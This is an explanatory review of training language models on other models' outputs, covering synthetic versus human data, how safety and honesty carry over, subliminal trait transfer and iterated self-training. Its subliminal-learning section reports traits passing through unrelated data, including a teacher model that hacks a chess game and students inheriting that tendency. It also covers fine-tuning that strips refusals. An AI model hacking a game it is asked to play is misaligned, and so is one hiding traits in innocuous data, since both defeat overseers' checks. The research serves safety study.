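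Gudibande and colleagues' broader pessimism about imitation has not held up for maths, science questions and code. After training on a teacher's output in the OpenThoughts dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model went from solving about one AIME problem in seven to two in three. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for something like this, since they found that imitation worked with narrow data and that closing the whole gap between student and teacher would take an enormous dataset. The OpenThoughts data is narrower than theirs and, at about 10 billion tokens, more than 60 times larger.

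It is much less clear that students can learn broad factual knowledge this way. OpenThinker3 scored 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialised academic knowledge, while the model it started from scored 12.7%.

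## How does model-written data compare with human-written demonstrations?

For maths and coding problems, fine-tuning on a strong model's solutions usually produces a better model than fine-tuning on human solutions to the same problems. The evidence on ordinary chat is weaker, because most comparisons change several things at once and rely on GPT-4 as the judge. Human-written prompts, however, still seem to work better for training than model-written ones.

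### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison fine-tunes the same base model on each dataset, because a better base model can make up for worse data. Both datasets should answer the same prompts, or the result may reflect differences in topic. They should also have the same number of examples and responses of similar length, since fine-tuned models reproduce the length of their training responses and judges favor longer ones. Any judge model should be unrelated to the model that wrote the data. Self-Instruct's comparison with InstructGPT used the same base model but different prompts and numbers of examples.

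Five studies come closer to a direct comparison. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) trained the same LLaMA models on 12 public datasets. The Humpback paper (Li, Yu and colleagues) measured how much a model gains as each of several datasets grows. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) and *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model solutions to the same problems. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) kept the teacher model fixed and changed who wrote the instructions.

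| Study | Same base model | Same prompts | Same number of examples | Similar length | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ivison and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | GPT-4 for chat, none for benchmarks |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | GPT-4, related to several teachers |
| Chandra and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Not controlled | None |
| Du and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly | None |
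| Ma and colleagues | Yes | No, by design | Yes, in some runs | Not controlled | GPT-4, from a different company than the teachers |

### One base model, twelve datasets

The table below shows some results for LLaMA 13B in the 2023 study. TyDiQA tests question answering in 11 languages. The HumanEval score is the share of problems solved within ten attempts, and the AlpacaEval win rates are against text-davinci-003.

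| Training data | Average response (tokens) | MMLU, % | GSM8K, % | TyDiQA | HumanEval, % | AlpacaEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| CoT (human-written reasoning) | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Open Assistant (volunteers) | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 29 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
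| Alpaca's instructions, GPT-4's answers | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | – | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Human mixture plus GPT data | – | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

The human mixture combines Open Assistant, another collection of answers written from scratch, and two collections based on older test questions. The larger mixture adds ShareGPT, GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, and coding examples from text-davinci-003. These additions raised scores slightly in maths, by 11 points in coding and by 21.5 points on AlpacaEval, but lowered them slightly on MMLU and TyDiQA.

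These gains don't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because the larger mixture also has about twice as many examples. One of the added datasets consists entirely of coding tasks, so better coding is expected. With LLaMA 65B, the human mixture slightly outscored the larger one on MMLU, GSM8K, TyDiQA and BIG-bench Hard, and trailed only in coding and chat.

Win rates also varied more within the model-written and human-written groups than between them. Models trained on a single model-written dataset had win rates from 5.0% to 70.5%, and those trained on a single human-written dataset had win rates from 3.2% to 58.1%. A model trained on volunteers' answers came within five points of one trained on GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions, even though GPT-4 was the judge and the volunteers' dataset had only two thirds as many examples.

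AlpacaEval and the benchmarks often ranked the datasets differently. The CoT data gave the best maths score of any single dataset shown here but one of the worst win rates, while Open Assistant raised the maths score by only half a point and had one of the best win rates. ShareGPT had the highest win rate, but it lowered the base model's TyDiQA score by almost 13 points. The correlation between a model's win rate and the number of different tokens in its average response was 0.96, so ranking the models by that number would have given almost the same order, although Wang, Ivison and colleagues don't think GPT-4 was merely counting tokens when it judged the responses.

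Eighteen researchers and students also compared models on 332 instructions, and their ratings, like GPT-4's, showed a large benefit from adding GPT data. However, GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human data, 48.6% to 43.4%, while the human raters more often found the 65-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable.

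### What ten times the data buys

Li, Yu and colleagues compared datasets at equal sizes, from 100 examples up to 51,200, with the same number of training steps for every dataset at a given size. They trained LLaMA 7B and fitted each dataset's results with

$$w = \alpha \log N + C,$$

where $w$ is the win rate against text-davinci-003 in per cent, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants for the dataset. Ten times the data therefore adds $\alpha \log 10$ points, whatever the starting size.

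How many points that is depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't specify. The same 7-billion-parameter base model had a win rate of 37.7% when trained on 100 of Humpback's selected examples. Going from 100 to Humpback's full 45,000 examples would raise this to about 56% with base-10 logarithms, 80% with natural logarithms and 99% with base 2. Base 10 seems most likely, because 99% is hardly believable and 80% would put the model level with the 33-billion-parameter Humpback, which scored 79.8% on AlpacaEval. These estimates are rough, since the prompts differed and the fitted curve may not pass exactly through 37.7%.

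| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | $\alpha$ | Gain from ten times the data, base 10 (points) | The same, natural logarithm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Web authors and volunteers | 6.95 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 | 5.4 | 12.4 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 4.43 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| LIMA | Website users and researchers | 2.86 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

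The datasets rank in the same order for both base models, and the ranking doesn't divide human-written data from model-written data. People wrote the responses in the dataset with the steepest curve, but models wrote most of its instructions and selected the instruction-response pairs. Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 have the same instructions, and the better teacher model used for Alpaca-GPT4 makes its slope 2.7 times as steep.

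A steeper slope also doesn't mean a dataset is better at a given size, because $C$ differs between datasets too. LIMA's slope is particularly uncertain because the dataset has only 1,000 examples. Its curve can cover little more than the two smallest sizes, and nobody knows whether 10,000 such examples would follow the same curve.

### People and models solving the same problems

Du and colleagues ran the most closely matched test. They took 50 competition problems from an online maths forum and asked volunteers, all former competitors, to write out their thinking in detail. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem, choosing lengths close to those of the human solutions. They then trained the base model Qwen2.5 32B on each set and tested it 64 times on 256 newer competition problems.

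| Source of the training solutions | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy, % | Majority vote of 64, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | – | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| People, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| People, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| People, fourth version edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
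| QwQ, correct answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| QwQ, wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2 | 33.6 |

Training on the human solutions did no better than showing the base model a few examples, and revising the solutions didn't help. The volunteers first added headings such as "But wait...", then added simpler special cases, and finally rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them. Removing QwQ's ten most common phrases like "But wait..." barely lowered the score, so copying them was unlikely to help. Du and colleagues suspect that people reconstruct their reasoning after solving a problem, and that a small dataset by several authors mixes too many styles.

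QwQ's 50 solutions were also much more useful than almost a hundred times as many from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, a tuned model that doesn't produce long reasoning traces, so having a model write the solutions wasn't enough by itself. QwQ also belongs to the same model family as the student, which may have helped. The result applies to very small datasets, and thousands of consistent human traces might do better.

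Chandra and colleagues used more examples, up to 7,500 per set, and smaller student models. Gemma 2 27B wrote solutions to the training problems of three benchmarks, and the researchers separated the correct solutions from the wrong ones. For some comparisons, the same model also paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details.

| Student and test | Human solutions, % | Human solutions, paraphrased, % | Model solutions, correct, % | Model solutions, wrong, % |
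|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29 | – | 38 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39 | – | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Students trained on wrong model-written solutions outscored even those trained on correct human-written ones. The figures are each student's highest test accuracy during training, so they all somewhat overstate performance. The smallest gap on MBPP is only about six of the 200 test tasks, but the advantage of model-written solutions appears in every row.

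A solution counts as "wrong" here if its final answer is wrong, though much of the working could still be sound. The researchers read ten wrong solutions from Gemma 2 27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. Training Gemma 2 2B only on solutions deliberately generated to be full of invented formulas cut its MATH score to 8%, compared with 17% after training on human solutions.

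### Why might a model's answers be easier to learn from?

Chandra and colleagues argue that model-written solutions are closer to what the student model would write. Gemma 2 2B's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct model-written ones. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) gives a similar explanation, after finding that more detailed answers didn't necessarily train better models. The gains from paraphrasing fit this account, since the mathematical content was meant to stay the same.

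Familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The deliberately flawed solutions were almost as familiar to the student, with a starting loss of 0.59, but they did the most harm. Paraphrasing the human solutions lowered their perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, a small change to account for gains of three to seven points on MATH.

Consistency is another possible explanation. One model paraphrased everything, so its versions were probably more alike than the originals. Researchers could test this by comparing solutions from one careful person with solutions from many, or by dividing the paraphrasing among several models. If the many-author versions did worse at the same starting loss, consistency would matter independently of that loss.

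Paraphrasing human solutions helps separate the effect of their content from the effect of their wording. Gemma 2 9B did best when trained on human solutions reworded by a model, better than when trained on that model's own solutions. Earlier experiments with rewritten web pages also found a small benefit from keeping human content.

### Human instructions with model answers

Ma and colleagues took the first message from 453,889 real conversations between people and chatbots, discarded the old replies, and had open models write new ones. They compared the results with Magpie datasets, in which the same teachers had also invented the requests. The student in each case was Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4 scored it on MT-Bench:

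| Teacher | Examples | Instructions from Magpie | Instructions from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The human instructions gained about 0.6 points, several times the variation of about 0.1 between repeated runs. Part of this lead may come from selection, because the researchers kept only the top-rated examples from their larger collection, about one in nine for the first row. MT-Bench also has only 80 questions, and because people wrote them all, it could favour a student model trained on human requests.

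The replies mattered more. A model trained on human-written instructions and the best of the original chatbot replies, from mid-2023, scored 4.15. Training on the same instructions with replies from Llama 3.1 405B raised the score to 6.82. Models wrote both sets of replies, so this is another comparison of teacher models and doesn't show how human-written replies would have done.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares prompts from real users and volunteers with model-written requests based on personas. The developers started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from one source at a time. Adding the human prompts raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 38.5, and adding the model-written requests raised it nearly as much, to 34.2. The model-written requests led to a much higher score on IFEval, 70.4 compared with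 48.8. Different teacher models answered the two sets, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. Still, real requests seem most useful for ordinary conversation, while invented ones can help train a particular skill.

### What a current recipe contains

Olmo 3's developers published an unusually detailed list of their training data. The SFT stage for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples, 42% of them in maths and science and 30% in coding. Models wrote essentially all the responses. QwQ-32B supplied most of the maths, code and precise instruction-following answers, and DeepSeek-R1 supplied those for chat and safety.

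Only about 4% of the examples use prompts from WildChat's users or Open Assistant's volunteers. People probably wrote a larger share of the questions than that, because some of the maths and coding problems are human-written too. Many of these problems appear more than once. The 753,000 maths examples include up to 16 answers to each problem, which implies roughly 47,000 different problems.

The non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, relied more on real requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of this recipe, lists 2.1 million examples, including 302,406 from WildChat and 7,132 from Open Assistant, which together make up about 15%. Another 11% or so teach the model to use tools, and GPT models wrote most of these examples in full, including the user's messages and the tools' outputs.

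Models also did much of the checking. GPT-4.1 wrote the tests used to filter QwQ's code, and programs checked whether answers met stated requirements such as a word limit. For the next stage, preference training, the developers paired answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one, so nobody had to rank the answers.

People still chose the sources, wrote the filtering rules, and decided which topics to reduce. The developers also built a small test by hand to see how filtering changed the model's behaviour. Their rules removed data with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, and answers that mentioned another developer or expressed Chinese political values.

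Olmo 3 reused many prompts from *Tulu 3* (2024), which had published its data, code and training procedure, and paired them with new answers. It also took 113,777 coding examples from Nvidia's Nemotron collection. In September 2026, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* described supervised fine-tuning on a strong model's traces as a practical way to train smaller reasoning models without reinforcement learning.

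### Is "no human data" really borrowed human data?

A developer who trains on a chat model's answers may not pay anyone to write or rank responses, but somebody usually paid for that work when the chat model was trained. For example, text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data, learned from human-written instructions and answers and from human preferences. Critics can reasonably say that such a project relies indirectly on human data.

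The mathematics of RLHF makes the argument more precise. In a standard idealised version, the tuned teacher's distribution is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, people's rankings give one a score 2 points higher, and $\beta$ is 1. The teacher then gives the preferred answer 88% of the time. A student trained on enough of the teacher's answers learns the same 88% without seeing any of the rankings.

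The 2023 results fit this argument. LLaMA 13B's win rate was 5.0% after training on Self-Instruct data from untuned GPT-3, and 21.9% after training on Alpaca's data from text-davinci-003. But the two models that wrote the data also differed in ability, and their answers differed in length. Unnatural Instructions also used a tuned model but produced a win rate of 8.4%, perhaps because its answers averaged 24 tokens. A cleaner test would create versions of one base model with and without human feedback, and have both answer the same prompts at the same length.

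The argument applies less well to reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can teach a model to reason without human rankings of each response. In the 50-problem experiment, training on QwQ's traces improved the student far more than training on detailed human solutions did, so the traces can't have been useful only as copies of such solutions. People still contributed the problems and most of the text the model first learned from.

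Projects described as using "no human data" can differ in how much they rely on human work. Self-Instruct had no tuned teacher model, whereas Magpie depends on the data that Meta used to tune Llama 3. A fair account of the human effort behind a dataset would include the work that went into the teacher model as well as what the new project added.

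## Do safety and honesty carry over with the data?

A student model can learn from its teacher to refuse dangerous requests, but only if the training data contains refusals. Alpaca's data contained few, and fine-tuning on such data can also make a model that was already safe less likely to refuse. Honesty carries over less well than politeness, because a student can copy its teacher's confident tone without having the same knowledge.

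### Learning to refuse

Gudibande and colleagues tested their ChatGPT imitators on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model to write something offensive. An automatic toxicity detector rated the imitators' continuations as much less toxic than those of the untuned models, and training on more ChatGPT data reduced toxicity further. They attribute this to the imitators learning to decline as ChatGPT does. But the test measures offensive language, so it would not catch a model that politely explains how to commit a crime.

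Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, had also learned from human feedback, but the Stanford group seldom prompted it for anything it might refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and gave it malicious instructions. Of the first 50 responses, 44 were unsafe.

They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the training data. The requests came from people who had tried to provoke an earlier model into harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals. Harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples and fell much further with 500 to 1,000. The added examples don't seem to have reduced the model's general helpfulness, since its win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without them and 33.0% with 2,000.

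However, the model began to refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues asked it 50 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model responded to more than half of them as if they were unsafe. The researchers suspect that the data had too few harmless questions with alarming words for the model to learn the difference.

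The form of the examples mattered too. Training on refusals to questions such as "How do I break into a house?" protected less well against commands such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house."

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Developers often fine-tune a model that can already refuse. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this with two harmless datasets, Alpaca and the human-written Dolly. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after a single pass over the data. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share with the worst score:

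| Model | Training data | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The problem isn't specific to model-written data, since Dolly, which people wrote, had a similar effect. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca helped only partly. With 1,000 of them, GPT-3.5's rate was still 22.1%, four times its rate before fine-tuning.

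Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the experiment with newer models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, training each model five times on each dataset. The models became more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending only on the random seed. A single run is therefore weak evidence that one dataset is safer than another.

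The Llama model lost much less of its safety when Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers to the same questions. This favours self-generation, at least for a model that is safe to begin with. A model's own answers are already likely under its weights, so training on them changes the model less.

Later studies found similar losses. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school maths problems substantially weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though less than training on harmful data did. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained models on only 100 harmless examples. The models had complied with almost no harmful requests before training, but afterwards they complied with up to 85.7% of them, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

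Guo and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity and found that the signal for refusing was still there after fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. This would explain why a few safety examples could bring the refusals back, and why a fixed refusal-style prefix could halve the rate of harmful answers without any training. Most of these experiments used small open models, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

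### Two small checks by dataset makers

Papers that introduce a dataset usually cover safety only briefly. The Humpback paper reports that its model often answered cautiously or refused when given 30 sensitive prompts. Even if all 30 answers had been safe, the true failure rate on such prompts could be about 10%.

Magpie reports that a safety classifier flagged less than 1% of its data, which could still be nearly 30,000 examples in a dataset of 3 million. This also tested only the data, not a model trained on it, and Alpaca and Dolly show that a model trained on harmless data can still comply with harmful requests.

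### Confidence without knowledge

The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained copied ChatGPT's authoritative tone almost perfectly but not its accuracy. Their paper repeats a warning from several other researchers that training a student to imitate a model with more knowledge teaches it to guess. Suppose the teacher model has learned when an obscure bridge opened and the student hasn't. To lower its loss, the student has to name a year, and nothing in the question indicates that it lacks this fact. After thousands of such examples, it learns to answer obscure questions with specific details whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

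Adding examples in which the teacher model answers "I don't know" has limited benefit, because they reflect gaps in the teacher's knowledge, which differ from the student's. Even Dromedary, which was trained on its own base model's answers, made up a biography for its paper's first author.

A student can also misidentify itself. If its training data includes ChatGPT saying "I am ChatGPT", the student may learn to repeat the sentence, which is false when the student says it. Developers have to correct this deliberately, as the Dromedary and Olmo 3 teams did. Such a claim is only weak evidence of distillation, because ChatGPT conversations are common on the web and the model may have been pretrained on them.

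### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A careful reader could find most of these problems by looking at the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an exception called subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual experiment:

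1. The researchers write a prompt telling a teacher model that it loves owls, then have it continue lists of numbers.
2. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about owls. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says owls.

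The result depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training updated all of a student's weights, it named cats 3% of the time. Another student was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With the smallest possible addition, it named cats 87% of the time.

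### Why the starting weights matter

The standard explanation concerns gradients, which determine the direction in which training moves a model's weights. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and learning the trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how this output responds to each weight. The two outputs differ by about $J\Delta$, so with a squared-error loss and learning rate $\eta$, one training step moves the student's weights by

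$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta.$$

The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step either goes partly in the teacher's direction or has no component along it. If the teacher learned the trait in one small gradient step, the student's step can't weaken the trait in the student and will usually strengthen it.

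For example, a model might have two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0. Its liking for owls is $a$, and its number output is $a + b$. Training the teacher to like owls raises its $a$ to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student trained to match that output raises both weights equally and ends with $a = b = 0.05$, which gives it half the teacher's liking for owls. In a student with different starting weights, the number output might depend on $b - a$ instead. Matching 0.1 would then lower $a$ to −0.05, and the student would like owls less than before.

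*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs that play no part in the teacher's training. The student is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it then recognises digits much better than chance. In the paper's experiments, this worked only when the two networks had the same starting weights. The exact guarantee holds for a single small training step, but real training takes many steps.

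The argument also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher only has a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such a prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Removing this direction while the teacher was writing its numbers almost completely prevented the trait from transferring.

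### How far the effect reaches

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether models must share starting weights for a trait to pass between them. They trained thousands of students from small base models and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Traits can therefore pass between models that don't share starting weights, but the effect is usually weak.

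That result applies to students trained on the teacher's text. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs from the same model.

Even between identical models, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the usual prompt method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. They also found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Feng and colleagues agree that this is typical for datasets of the usual size, but they found that transfer can occur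 with far more data, so the effect isn't purely a product of LoRA.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on traits more consequential than a love of wolves. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary Alpaca instructions, leaving out anything about letters or spelling. When a student from the same model trained on these answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a stronger version of the experiment. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. In another test, the teacher tended to cheat at computer chess by hacking the game. Students trained on its number lists, with access to its token probabilities, tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

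For instruction data, the risk is greatest when teacher and student start from the same base model, as they do in Self-Instruct and Dromedary, or when a company trains a new assistant on an older one's answers. A filter that checks only the text may miss the problem.

Text can sometimes also carry a preference between model families. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which filtered answers to Alpaca's instructions carried such a preference. The answers seem to have kept subtle traces of it, which people and judge models could often find by reading them.

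### Do illicitly distilled models lose their safeguards?

In a February 2026 post accusing three Chinese companies of illicit distillation, Anthropic argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy. The post includes no test of this claim, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making it.

The claim is plausible if it means that safeguards don't carry over automatically. Anthropic says the companies mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and answers to such requests would contain few refusals. Alpaca shows what can happen when a base model learns from data like that, and the experiments with harmless data suggest that a student could also lose refusals it already had. Subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer the missing safeguards, because the companies' base models presumably have different starting weights from Claude's.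 Safeguards that a company runs outside the model, such as account monitoring, can't be passed on through the model's answers.

Distilled models can be safe. Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned to decline requests by training on ChatGPT's conversations, and Bianchi and colleagues made a model much safer with a few hundred examples. A developer can add safeguards with little data, or leave refusals out of the training set, whether or not it had permission to use the teacher's answers. Whether a particular distilled model is safe can therefore only be determined by testing it.

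## How far can a model improve by training on its own output again and again?

Researchers who train a language model repeatedly on its own output have reported gains for two to four rounds, usually smaller each time. The size of the gain depends on the step that selects or checks the output. If that step adds information missing from the model's ordinary answers, the next version can be better. Otherwise, the model mostly becomes more consistent, whether right or wrong, and its text becomes less varied.

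### What a second round can add

An improved model may select better training examples, as in Humpback's second round, where a more accurate rater chose again from the same pairs. It may also write better responses. But a round of training can also only make the model's most common answers more common.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and a filter keeps correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If $p'$ is the share of correct answers among those kept, then

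$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The filter helps only if $a$ is greater than $b$. With $p = 0.4$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 55%. A second round with an equally good filter would raise it to 68%. But the filter will probably be less effective in the second round, because it has already accepted most of the errors that remain.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a method that has no separate check and rewards each response with the log probability the model already gives it. In the simplest case, each round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time would be right 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. If it had started at 40%, it would be right only 4% of the time after three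 rounds.

### Can a model check better than it answers?

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers a model keeps after checking minus the accuracy of all its answers. The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families and had each model check its own.

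On school maths, medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned step by step about an answer before judging it. Llama 2 7B had no gap with nearly any method of checking. On factual questions, every Qwen2 model had a gap of less than one percentage point, probably because checking an answer takes the same factual knowledge as producing it. The largest gap was on small sudoku puzzles, where selection raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Smaller Qwen2 models had almost no gap on these puzzles, although a finished sudoku is easy to check by rule.

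Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen1.5 models repeatedly on the school maths answers they had kept. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The trained models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it within many. Training had made their usual answers more frequent and eliminated some rare correct ones.

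### Three iterated methods

In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained Vicuna 7B to criticise and revise its own answers, using examples that GPT-4 wrote for about 5,500 maths problems. In each later round, the model answered new problems, revised its answers and discarded the revisions it judged wrong. The researchers then trained it to give the remaining revised answers directly.

SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, contrasts the model's responses with those in a fixed dataset. For each prompt $x$, let $y$ be the dataset's response and $y'$ the current model's. With $p_t$ as the current model and $p_\theta$ as the next one, the loss is

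$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\lambda\Delta}\right)\right], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}.$$

At the start of a round, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes $y$ twice as likely and $y'$ half as likely, and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss falls to 0.22. Once the model writes responses just like the dataset's, $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable and no further change lowers the average loss, so the dataset limits how far the model can improve.

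In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model generate and score its own training responses. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written prompt-response pairs from Open Assistant and 1,630 examples of how to score responses. In each round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses using direct preference optimisation.

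The table starts each method just before its first round of self-training:

| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF, GSM8K (%) | 25.4 | 27.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 | – | None |
| SPIN, average of six benchmarks (%) | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 | None |
| SPIN, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.94 | 6.46 | 6.65 | 6.78 | – | GPT-4 |
| Self-Rewarding, AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – | GPT-4 |
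| Self-Rewarding, MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 | – | – | GPT-4 |
| Self-Rewarding, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 | – | – | None |

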